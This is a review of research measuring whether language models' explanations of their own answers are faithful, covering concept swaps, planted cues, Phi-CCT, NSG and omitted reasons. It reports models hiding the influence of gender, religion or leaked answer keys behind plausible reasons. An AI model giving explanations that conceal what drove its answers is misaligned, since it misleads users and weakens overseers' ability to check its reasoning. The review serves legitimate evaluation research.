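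### Changing whole concepts

People usually explain a decision by citing concepts, such as someone's age, experience or symptoms, rather than single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore changed whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the older applicant, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited the applicants' ages and personal traits, but never gender.

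Their method uses a helper model to list the concepts in a question and to write new versions in which one concept is different or missing. The target model answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept C on the answer to a question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D(P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

where P(Y | x) is the probability of each possible answer, c′ is an alternative value of the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Next, the helper model reads the target model's explanations and works out how often they imply that C influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across all of its concepts. It is high when the explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite the others. Because one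 question contains only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

One question that Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. The low-income man had asked for help with the measurements while the rich man checked the oven temperature. GPT-4o nearly always gave the reasonable answer that this was undetermined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, leaving the actions just as ambiguous, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Wealth had by far the largest effect of any concept in the question, at 0.64 against 0.03 for the men's tasks, yet the explanations always cited the tasks and never cited wealth. The researchers think the cause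 is safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups.

Across 30 questions about stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical licensing exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the margins of error are very wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on stereotypes), so these results don't establish that GPT-3.5 explains itself better than the newer models. A single score also can't show what kind of influence the explanations left out. GPT-3.5's omissions were arguably worse because they more often concealed a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed a safety measure.

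The helper model may also write cases that make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer patients' records, it produced medically inconsistent cases. They also object that changing one concept at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how several concepts work together.

### Why counting mentions is not enough

A model could get full marks on the inserted-word test by copying out the whole question as its explanation, but a reader couldn't tell from that which words mattered. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) found a milder form of this problem. On a set of common-sense questions, the largest Llama 2 model mentioned 76 percent of the inserted words that changed its answer, its best result on any of three datasets. But its explanations there were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned words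 that hadn't changed the answer almost as often.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, published by the same group in 2025, defines the problem more generally. A score is "α-gameable" if a model can reach the value α even when the factors its explanations mention have no statistical connection to the factors that influenced its answers. The mention rate is 1-gameable, because the copying model gets a perfect score.

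To fix this, the experimenter also has to count the trials in which the answer stayed the same. Suppose that she makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The mention rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. But the explanations also mention 30 percent of the words that made no difference. The Phi-CCT, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each trial: whether the answer changed, and whether the explanation mentioned the word. For a table like this one it comes to

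φ = (12 × 56 − 8 × 24) / √(20 × 80 × 36 × 64) = 480 / 1920 = 0.25

The highest possible value is 1, which a model gets if it mentions exactly the words that changed its answers. A model that mentions 30 percent of the words in each row gets 0. If a model mentions every word, the correlation is undefined, and researchers count that as 0 too.

### Counting the size of the change

The Phi-CCT is a simplified version of the Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT, from the 2024 paper. The CCT also correlates mentions with influence, but it measures influence by how far the probabilities of the possible answers move. Suppose that one word raises the probability of "yes" from 49 to 51 percent, while another raises it from 1 to 49 percent. Only the first word changes which answer is more likely, although the second had a much larger effect. The CCT uses the total variation distance,

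TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over all possible answers. With only two answers to choose from, the distance is 0.02 for the first word and 0.48 for the second.

For the largest Llama 2 model, the three datasets rank differently by CCT than by mention rate. The common-sense questions, where the model had its best mention rate, gave its lowest CCT, 0.08. Its CCT was 0.41 on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open, where its explanations were more selective. In one case, the experimenters inserted "joyous" before "horses", and the model became much more confident that the horses were not scrawny. Its explanation, that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny, is poor logic but does mention the word that raised its confidence.

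The CCT needs a model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. Siegel and colleagues found that the Phi-CCT, which doesn't need them, gives much the same results. Across their experiments on 75 models, the Phi-CCT accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the CCT, while the mention rate accounted for 9 percent.

A weakness of both correlations is that they depend on how often the insertions change the answer, and most random words don't change it. On one dataset, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B. Suppose the worked case had 1,000 insertions instead of 100, 20 of them still changed the answer, and the model still mentioned 60 percent of the influential words and 30 percent of the others. The Phi-CCT would drop from 0.25 to 0.09, although the model explained itself just as well. A terser model that mentioned only 6 of the 20 influential words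 and 49 of the 980 others would score higher, at 0.15.

To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations at several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". At each length, they recorded how often the model mentioned influential words and how often it mentioned harmless ones. They plotted the two rates against each other and measured the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. It runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about what mattered, to 1. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a simpler score for cues, the geometric mean of the two success rates. This score would be √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65, for the worked case and 0 for a model that mentioned everything.

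These studies reached different results on whether larger models do better. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were consistently more faithful. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged cues, and Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful until they were trained to be. The difference may come from what the experimenters inserted into the questions. Siegel and colleagues added ordinary adjectives and adverbs to common-sense questions. They point out that a capable model will probably solve such questions the way people do, so an explanation that sounds right to people will often be true. This is no longer the case when a planted cue changes the answer, because the most plausible explanation would leave out the cue.

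Explaining an answer in ordinary words doesn't guarantee a good score either. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* reports Phi-CCT scores near zero for two fairly recent small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, before they were trained on a reward derived from that measure.

### Factors that nobody thought to test

All these tests cover only the factor the experimenter chose. A model's explanations might always mention the effect of a professor's opinion but still omit the effect of a patient's age. Atanasova and colleagues accept that even a perfect score on their tests would not show that a model's explanations are faithful.

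*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) partly overcomes this by automating the search. A language model reads 30 examples of a task, such as deciding on loan applications, and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it then writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without, and the target model decides on both. If the feature has no effect, about as many applications should succeed only with it as succeed only without it. A statistical test checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain, using a stricter threshold when there are more features to test. The search reports a feature if the difference passes this test and the feature appears as a reason in the chain of thought in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed.

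The experimenters ran this search on seven models and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without saying so. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't ask for any language. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a single sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where its decision changed. In one such pair, the applicant's finances were identical in both versions, but the model treated the debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good creditworthiness in the other.

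To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The search found 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly did not flag any of the open ones. It still can't find a bias that the suggesting model doesn't propose. So the search makes the objection less serious, but no finite list of features would answer it completely.

Changing one thing at a time can also hide a factor that does matter. Suppose a model would deny a loan either for a recent bankruptcy or for having no income, and an applicant has both problems. Removing the bankruptcy doesn't change the decision, so the test records it as having no influence. If the explanation cites the bankruptcy, the Phi-CCT counts this as a false mention, although many people would call it a good reason. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant reasons, but none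 of their measures solves it.

### Cues that stop working

A planted cue is informative only if it changes the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the standard cues reliably, and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in the document it published with that model that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and expect it to affect every test that relies on catching a model in an error. If a model resists 99 cues out of 100, its mention rate is based on the one remaining case, which may be unusual. Answers that change by chance will also make up a larger share of the cases where a cue seems to have worked.

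Cues still change the answers of some models. Some of the open-weight models in Young's study came out as late as early 2026, and cues changed their answers in at least a fifth of runs. But Young's cues were unusually blunt, and one of them explicitly told the model to use the leaked answer. In Hase and Potts's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one group of cues changed its answers to exam questions 35 percent of the time, and another group 16 percent. These results show that cues remain useful for testing many widely used models, but they don't settle whether cues still work on the strongest ones.

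Experimenters can also look for influences that a model has less reason to resist. A careful model should ignore a stranger's claim to know the answer to a science question, but it may have no reason to suspect that a loan application's tone or the applicant's name might affect its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found such effects in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, but needed hundreds or thousands of applications to detect them. So tests on capable models may still work, but they need far more data to find each influence. Mayne and colleagues prefer to measure how well explanations help someone predict the model's other answers, rather than search for errors.

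### Mentioning a factor without giving it as a reason

A model might write, "A professor thinks the answer is B, but I will work it out for myself", and then choose B because of the professor. A search for the word "professor" would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the model denies the influence. The same search would miss an acknowledgement such as "the expert quoted above convinced me". Siegel and colleagues used this kind of word matching, and list both kinds of mistake among the limits of their method. They tried using language models as judges instead, but early results suggested that these would make other kinds of errors.

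Young's results show how much the scoring method matters. He scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. For one score, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For the other, he searched for key phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Planted cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
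|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

From the first column, Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, and most open about breaking rules. In the second column, however, models acknowledge the professor's opinion more than any other cue, probably because they often repeat what the professor thinks without saying that it persuaded them. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what "faithful" means, so a better judge would not settle it.

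Arcuschin and colleagues count a fact as cited only if the explanation addresses it when justifying the decision. Explicitly setting the fact aside counts, but merely repeating it from the application doesn't. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, often mentioned an applicant's background and then called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search treated such features as disclosed, even though they may have changed the decision. If they did, a reader would see the background mentioned but get the wrong idea of its effect. People also find these cases hard to classify. When two of the authors separately labelled 100 explanations, their agreement was substantial but far from perfect (0.74, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

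*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can also be accurate without mentioning the cue. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look at option B more closely and notice a good argument for it. The model would then be right to give that argument as its reason. Atanasova and colleagues raise a similar possibility for inserted words, which might shift a model's attention to another part of the question. They think such cases are rare, and that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway because it changed the answer. That is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to tell people when the answer would have been different. Someone who read only the argument for B could not tell that the model would have chosen another option without the professor's opinion.

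## Whether the explanation helps predict the model's other answers

A tester can also check whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do. In a test of counterfactual simulatability, a predictor sees a question, the target model's answer, and a second, slightly different question. The predictor guesses how the model will answer the second question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. For the heart patient in his forties, an explanation that cites only his normal test results would lead a predictor to expect the same answer for an older man, while one that also mentioned his age might not.

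Philosophers ask what-if questions of the person who claims to understand something. In this test, the reader of the explanation answers them instead, so the score depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

### From forward simulation to nearby questions

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two exercises of this kind. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how the input must change for the model to give a different one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead gave people a changed input and asked them to predict the model's answer, which is easier to do on a large scale than asking people to invent changes. They tested 32 undergraduates on explanations from five algorithms.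 Some of these explanations listed the most influential words in a film review. Only one algorithm clearly improved the students' accuracy in predicting answers to changed inputs, by 9.5 percentage points from an average of 63 percent. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

Forward simulation has a flaw when a model explains itself in words, because the explanation can give away the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with "exhaustion" as one of the options. The model's explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone could pick out the model's answer from that without learning why the model chose it. But good explanations often give away the answer too. The researchers estimate that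 explanations written by people did so about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

Hase and colleagues therefore kept these explanations but scored them separately:

LAS = ½ (G₀ + G₁)

The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is based on how much explanations help a predictor guess the model's answers. The gain on one question is 1 if the predictor is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The LAS is the mean of two average gains, one for explanations that give away the answer (the predictor can name it after reading only the explanation) and one for the rest. Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations give away the answer and have an average gain of 0.2, while the other 10 have an average gain of −0.1. The plain average is 0.17, but the LAS is only 0.05 because the two groups have equal weight.

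Counterfactual simulation mostly avoids the problem, because an explanation of one answer seldom states the answer to a different question.

### A hummingbird, a pea and a dollar bill

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to large language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues had language models write such follow-up questions, and people or GPT-4 predicted the model's answers wherever the explanation implied one. An explanation's precision was the share of these predictions that matched the model's actual answers. They also measured its generality, meaning the variety of questions it helps to answer.

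In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of between 77 and 84 percent. Chains of thought did no better than explanations written after the answer. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more precise.

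But a precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanation. Their follow-up questions could also depend on facts that the explanation didn't contain. In one example they gave a model to show it how to write such questions, the target model answers that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. A predictor can't answer this without knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues object that such a question mainly tests whether the model and the predictor believe the same things about the world.

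Chen and colleagues had recognised this difficulty. A model's explanation might be that omnivores can use chopsticks. If the model also has the false belief that pigs are not omnivores, its answer that pigs can't use chopsticks is consistent with that explanation. The researchers told predictors to follow the model's stated reasoning but fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long. As a result, a model can lose marks for an odd belief even when its explanation is accurate.

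### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain or NSG, to deal with both problems. It compares predictions made with and without the explanation:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictors' accuracy when they see only the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question. A₁ is their accuracy when they see the explanation as well. Suppose that predictors get 70 out of 100 guesses right without the explanations and 79 right with them. Then

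NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

The predictors made 30 mistakes without the explanations and 21 with them, so the explanations removed 30 percent of the mistakes. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 15 guesses and spoiled 6 others. A score of 1 means the explanations eliminated every mistake, 0 means the number of mistakes stayed the same, and a negative score means it rose.

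The division matters because a model that is easy to predict leaves little room for improvement. A rise from 90 to 93 percent also scores 0.30, though it is only a third as large. But the score becomes unstable when predictors hardly need the explanation. If their accuracy falls from 98 to 97 percent, the NSG is −0.50.

Mayne and colleagues took most of their questions from existing tables of data to avoid follow-up questions like the one about the dollar bill. Each row of a table describes a person, such as a heart patient or a bank customer, and each column holds one feature. The researchers grouped ages, incomes and other numbers into ranges, then paired each row with others that differed from it in at most two features. They used a row only if it had at least ten such neighbours, and chose neighbours with a mix of true outcomes, so that some had the disease and others did not. A template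 then turned each row into sentences. Because the rows come from real data, the second patient shown to the predictor really existed. An earlier method, applied to the breast cancer table, had produced a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

They drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The last two are less natural than the rest, because the employee data is synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas.

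Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and averaged their results so that a target model's score would not depend on the quirks of a single predictor. The five sets of results broadly agreed on which target models had the most helpful explanations (0.75, where 1 is complete agreement).

### What the scores were

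Explanations improved prediction for all 18 target models, with scores from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The table shows the scores for eight of them. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
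| Qwen3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The six Qwen models improved steadily from the smallest to the largest. But Gemma 3 4B scored highest overall, ahead of much larger models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5. Letting models reason for longer barely improved their scores. Among the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought did, although the chain of thought was over five times as long on average.

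Gemma 3 4B ranked first, but with explanations, predictors were correct about 81 percent of the time for both it and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus scored lower because its answers were easier to predict without explanations.

The scores varied more between datasets than between models. The average was 42.8 percent on diabetes and 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores, down to −30.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B, so predictors would have done better to ignore these models' explanations. Mayne and colleagues also tried a set of written questions about social stereotypes, where Qwen3-32B scored 9.4 percent and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9 percent. Matton and colleagues had also found some explanations misleading on questions about social groups. But the datasets differ in difficulty and many other ways, so these results don't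 show that moral or social content makes the explanations worse.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1 percent of cases for Qwen3 0.6B and in about 6 to 9 percent for the larger models they list. The name is slightly too strong, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, and they may have got some of these questions wrong anyway.

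In one of the clearest cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should carry on into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same mix of occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. But when the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, although it had justified the first by a principle of "not taking active measures" to cause direct harm. Neither model's explanation mentioned gender. (Mayne and colleagues attribute the quoted words to GPT-5.2 in their main text, but their transcripts show that they were Claude's.)

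In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It predicted the opposite for a Black divorced woman with the same job, education and hours. The explanation had not mentioned race or marital status. Since both features changed at once, the pair can't show which of them mattered.

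In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common than usual when race, sex or age did, so models do not seem to be mostly hiding social biases. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy was the feature most associated with misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

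### The limit set by the model's own randomness

No explanation could make prediction perfect if the target model sometimes answers the same question differently. In the main experiment, each model answered each question only once, so a prediction based on an accurate explanation could be marked wrong even if it matched the answer the model would give in most runs.

To measure the effect of randomness in the models' answers, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer all the questions many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knows the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor's NSG would be 77.8 percent, which corresponds to guessing right about 94 percent of the time. The actual score was 35.6 percent, so the explanations provided a little under half of the possible improvement. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91.0 percent and the actual score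 was 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but most of it remains even when the model answers consistently.

The test also cannot give credit for an explanation that the choice was random. On one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because the instructions required a choice. To check this, an experimenter would have to ask the question many times and see whether the answers varied.

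### Generated questions and human predictors

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also compared predictions with and without explanations, but changed the wording of general-knowledge questions. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions freely. Others followed rules from the study of conversation, such as replacing "all" with "some", so that "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?". The target models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

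When language models made the predictions, explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These gains are much larger than the 4 to 11 points that Mayne and colleagues found, but the two experiments are hard to compare because a general-knowledge explanation often contains a fact that answers the next question, while an explanation about one patient has to show how the model weighs several features. The weaker predictor also had low accuracy without explanations. On one type of question it was right only 40.5 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

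The 28 human volunteers gained far less. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. They did not improve overall on the questions that language models had written freely. Hong and Roth say that explanations consistently helped both people and models, but the volunteers' accuracy barely rose, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

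The volunteers' notes help explain this. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the second question. Sometimes a vivid but irrelevant detail misled them. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

### Can a false explanation help, or a true one fail to?

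Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. Hong and Roth instead measure whether explanations are useful, and say explicitly that an explanation can help people predict a model without faithfully describing how it works.

A false explanation can still help someone predict a model's answers. When Claude said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it misdescribed its own computation, but anyone who believed it would correctly predict that Claude would answer 94 to 36 plus 58. Carrying the 1 gives the same results as the procedure Claude used, so a test that compares only results can't distinguish the two. This matters a great deal to a user who wants to know how the network adds, but little to one who wants to know what the model will say next.

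A false reason can also help people predict the model's answers if it is correlated with the true one. Suppose a model judges the risk of breast cancer recurrence by the patient's age but says it used her menopausal status. Most older patients have been through menopause and most younger ones have not, so someone who trusts the explanation will often predict correctly. Only a pair of patients who differ in one of these features but not the other would expose the error, and such pairs are rare among real patients. Changing one feature at a time would separate the two reasons, but it sometimes produces patients who could not exist.

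Explanations might also help by drawing the predictor's attention back to the original answer. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, the five predictors wrongly expected a different answer 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation, and 12 to 20 percent of the time with it. Any confident argument for the original answer might have had some of this effect, and explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped almost as much as the target model's own.

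True explanations can also fail to help. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful account of it, but no human could use it to predict anything. An accurate explanation may also tell the predictor nothing new. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The stronger two had fewer mistakes to correct, but even so, explanations removed a smaller share of them, just under a quarter compared with about a third for the others. A target model's score could therefore fall as predictors improve, even if its explanations stayed the same.

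A high score shows that the explanations carry information about how the model behaves, but explanations with a low score may still be true. For some purposes, information about behavior is enough. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses predictability as a training goal, gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The policy would be silly, but if the statement is accurate, a developer can tell which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

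### Beyond yes-or-no answers

Each question in the main NSG experiment had only two possible answers. If a model writes a summary or gives advice instead, a predictor can't be expected to guess the exact words. Chen and colleagues consider a model that says it puts the names of people and places first when it summarises a document. Many summaries would fit that description, so a predictor could understand the model perfectly and still write a different one. They suggest showing the predictor the real summary among several fakes, but then the result depends on how well the experimenter chooses the fakes.

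The inputs were also simple, with 8 to 13 features in each table, and the second input was always close to the first. When Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to differ, Qwen3-32B's score fell. An explanation of one decision may therefore be of little help in predicting the model's answers to less similar cases. On open-ended prompts, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors, and that training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

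The NSG is also an average, so a good score can hide serious failures. GPT-5.2's explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes, but 7.7 percent of the explanations left all five predictors wrong. A doctor who reads a single explanation can't tell from the average whether it is one of these. The model's stated confidence offers a weak clue. Across all the models, explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model's stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, though it was seldom low. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure may not give enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

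## Whether the explanation leaves anything important out

A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit of $100,000. That was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But a family that acted on the explanation, brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

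In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) scored 141,750 explanations of refusals like this one, written by 20 models for seven sets of rules on welfare benefits and computer access. Because fixed rules had made the decisions, Arunkumar V could compute every true reason exactly, which nobody can do for a model's own decisions. If a refusal has several independent reasons, an explanation shows the applicant how to succeed only if it includes something from each of them.

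Checking that an explanation is correct does not reveal this kind of omission. When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether a small model's explanation cited a true reason was a very good way to predict whether acting on it could work (0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When there were several reasons, the same check was no better than chance, at 0.49 across all the models. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37 percent would still have left the applicant with a refusal. Language models acting as judges approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct. A strong judge detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would change the outcome.

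### Deleting words and measuring the drop

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for an older kind of explanation, in which a model or an algorithm highlights the words in the input that support the answer. An experimenter first deletes the highlighted words, then deletes everything else, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls each time:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

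sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here m(x) is the probability that the model gives its answer on the full input x, r is the highlighted text, and x∖r is the input without that text. Suppose the probability is 0.90 on the full input, 0.35 without the highlighted words, and 0.80 with only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model relied on the highlighted words. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because those words were then nearly enough for the model to reach the same answer. Either score can be negative. If the probability rises when the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is negative and the model probably did not rely on them.

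On these measures, the housing explanation has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because the assets alone guarantee a refusal. Its comprehensiveness score is also 0, because the family would be refused even without the excess assets, but on this measure 0 is a bad score. DeYoung and colleagues take low comprehensiveness as a sign that the highlighted words had no influence, but it can also mean that the explanation left out a second reason that was enough by itself. The sufficiency score helps distinguish the two cases, because irrelevant words would not usually lead to the same answer on their own.

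DeYoung and colleagues used the scores to compare ways of ranking words by importance. They deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in each ranking and averaged the results. On film reviews, a method called LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while ranking words in random order scored 0.058 and 0.330. A ranking by attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each word, matched the words people had marked more closely than LIME did. But deleting its top words lowered the probability by only 0.129, so the more plausible ranking was less faithful by this measure. LIME has an advantage on this test, however, because it ranks words by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes, much as the test does.

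### When there is nothing to delete

A model's written explanation may not point to any particular words in the input. If it says that a patient's "overall picture is reassuring", an experimenter has no obvious text to remove. Even when the explanation names a detail, removing it can leave an odd or broken input. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that language models still classify a text as positive or negative after every word that expresses a feeling has been removed, and that they answer questions whose essential information is missing. The models may be relying on what they learned in training. A model may also refuse to answer a strange input, or change its answer because of a missing comma. So if the answer stays the same after the deletion, the explanation may have been wrong or the model may have guessed. If the answer changes, the explanation may have been right or the damaged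 text may have confused the model.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, offers an alternative that requires no access to the model's probabilities. It checks explanations by putting a question back to the same model in a separate session. In one version, the model blanks out the words that matter to its answer, and the experimenter then checks that it can no longer answer from the rest. Siegel and colleagues object that the model could pass by blanking out nearly all the words, because nothing limits how many it may remove.

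Another option is to restrict what the model may cite. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave models invented profiles of 100 clients, each with 18 features such as age and financial goals, and asked them to choose one of 13 financial advisors for each client. The models also had to pick, from a fixed list, the three features that had most influenced each choice. The researchers then gave each feature two scores. Its necessity score was how often the choice changed when they replaced its value with a very different one. Its sufficiency score was how often the choice stayed the same when they kept that feature and marked the other 17 as unknown, so here a high score is good.

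Across eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, a feature the model hadn't cited scored higher than the weakest one it had cited in about 58 percent of cases, on either measure. Models were limited to three features, but they could have named the stronger feature instead of the weaker one. The average necessity score was 0.70 for the strongest uncited feature, compared with 0.73 for the feature models listed first and 0.48 for the one they listed third.

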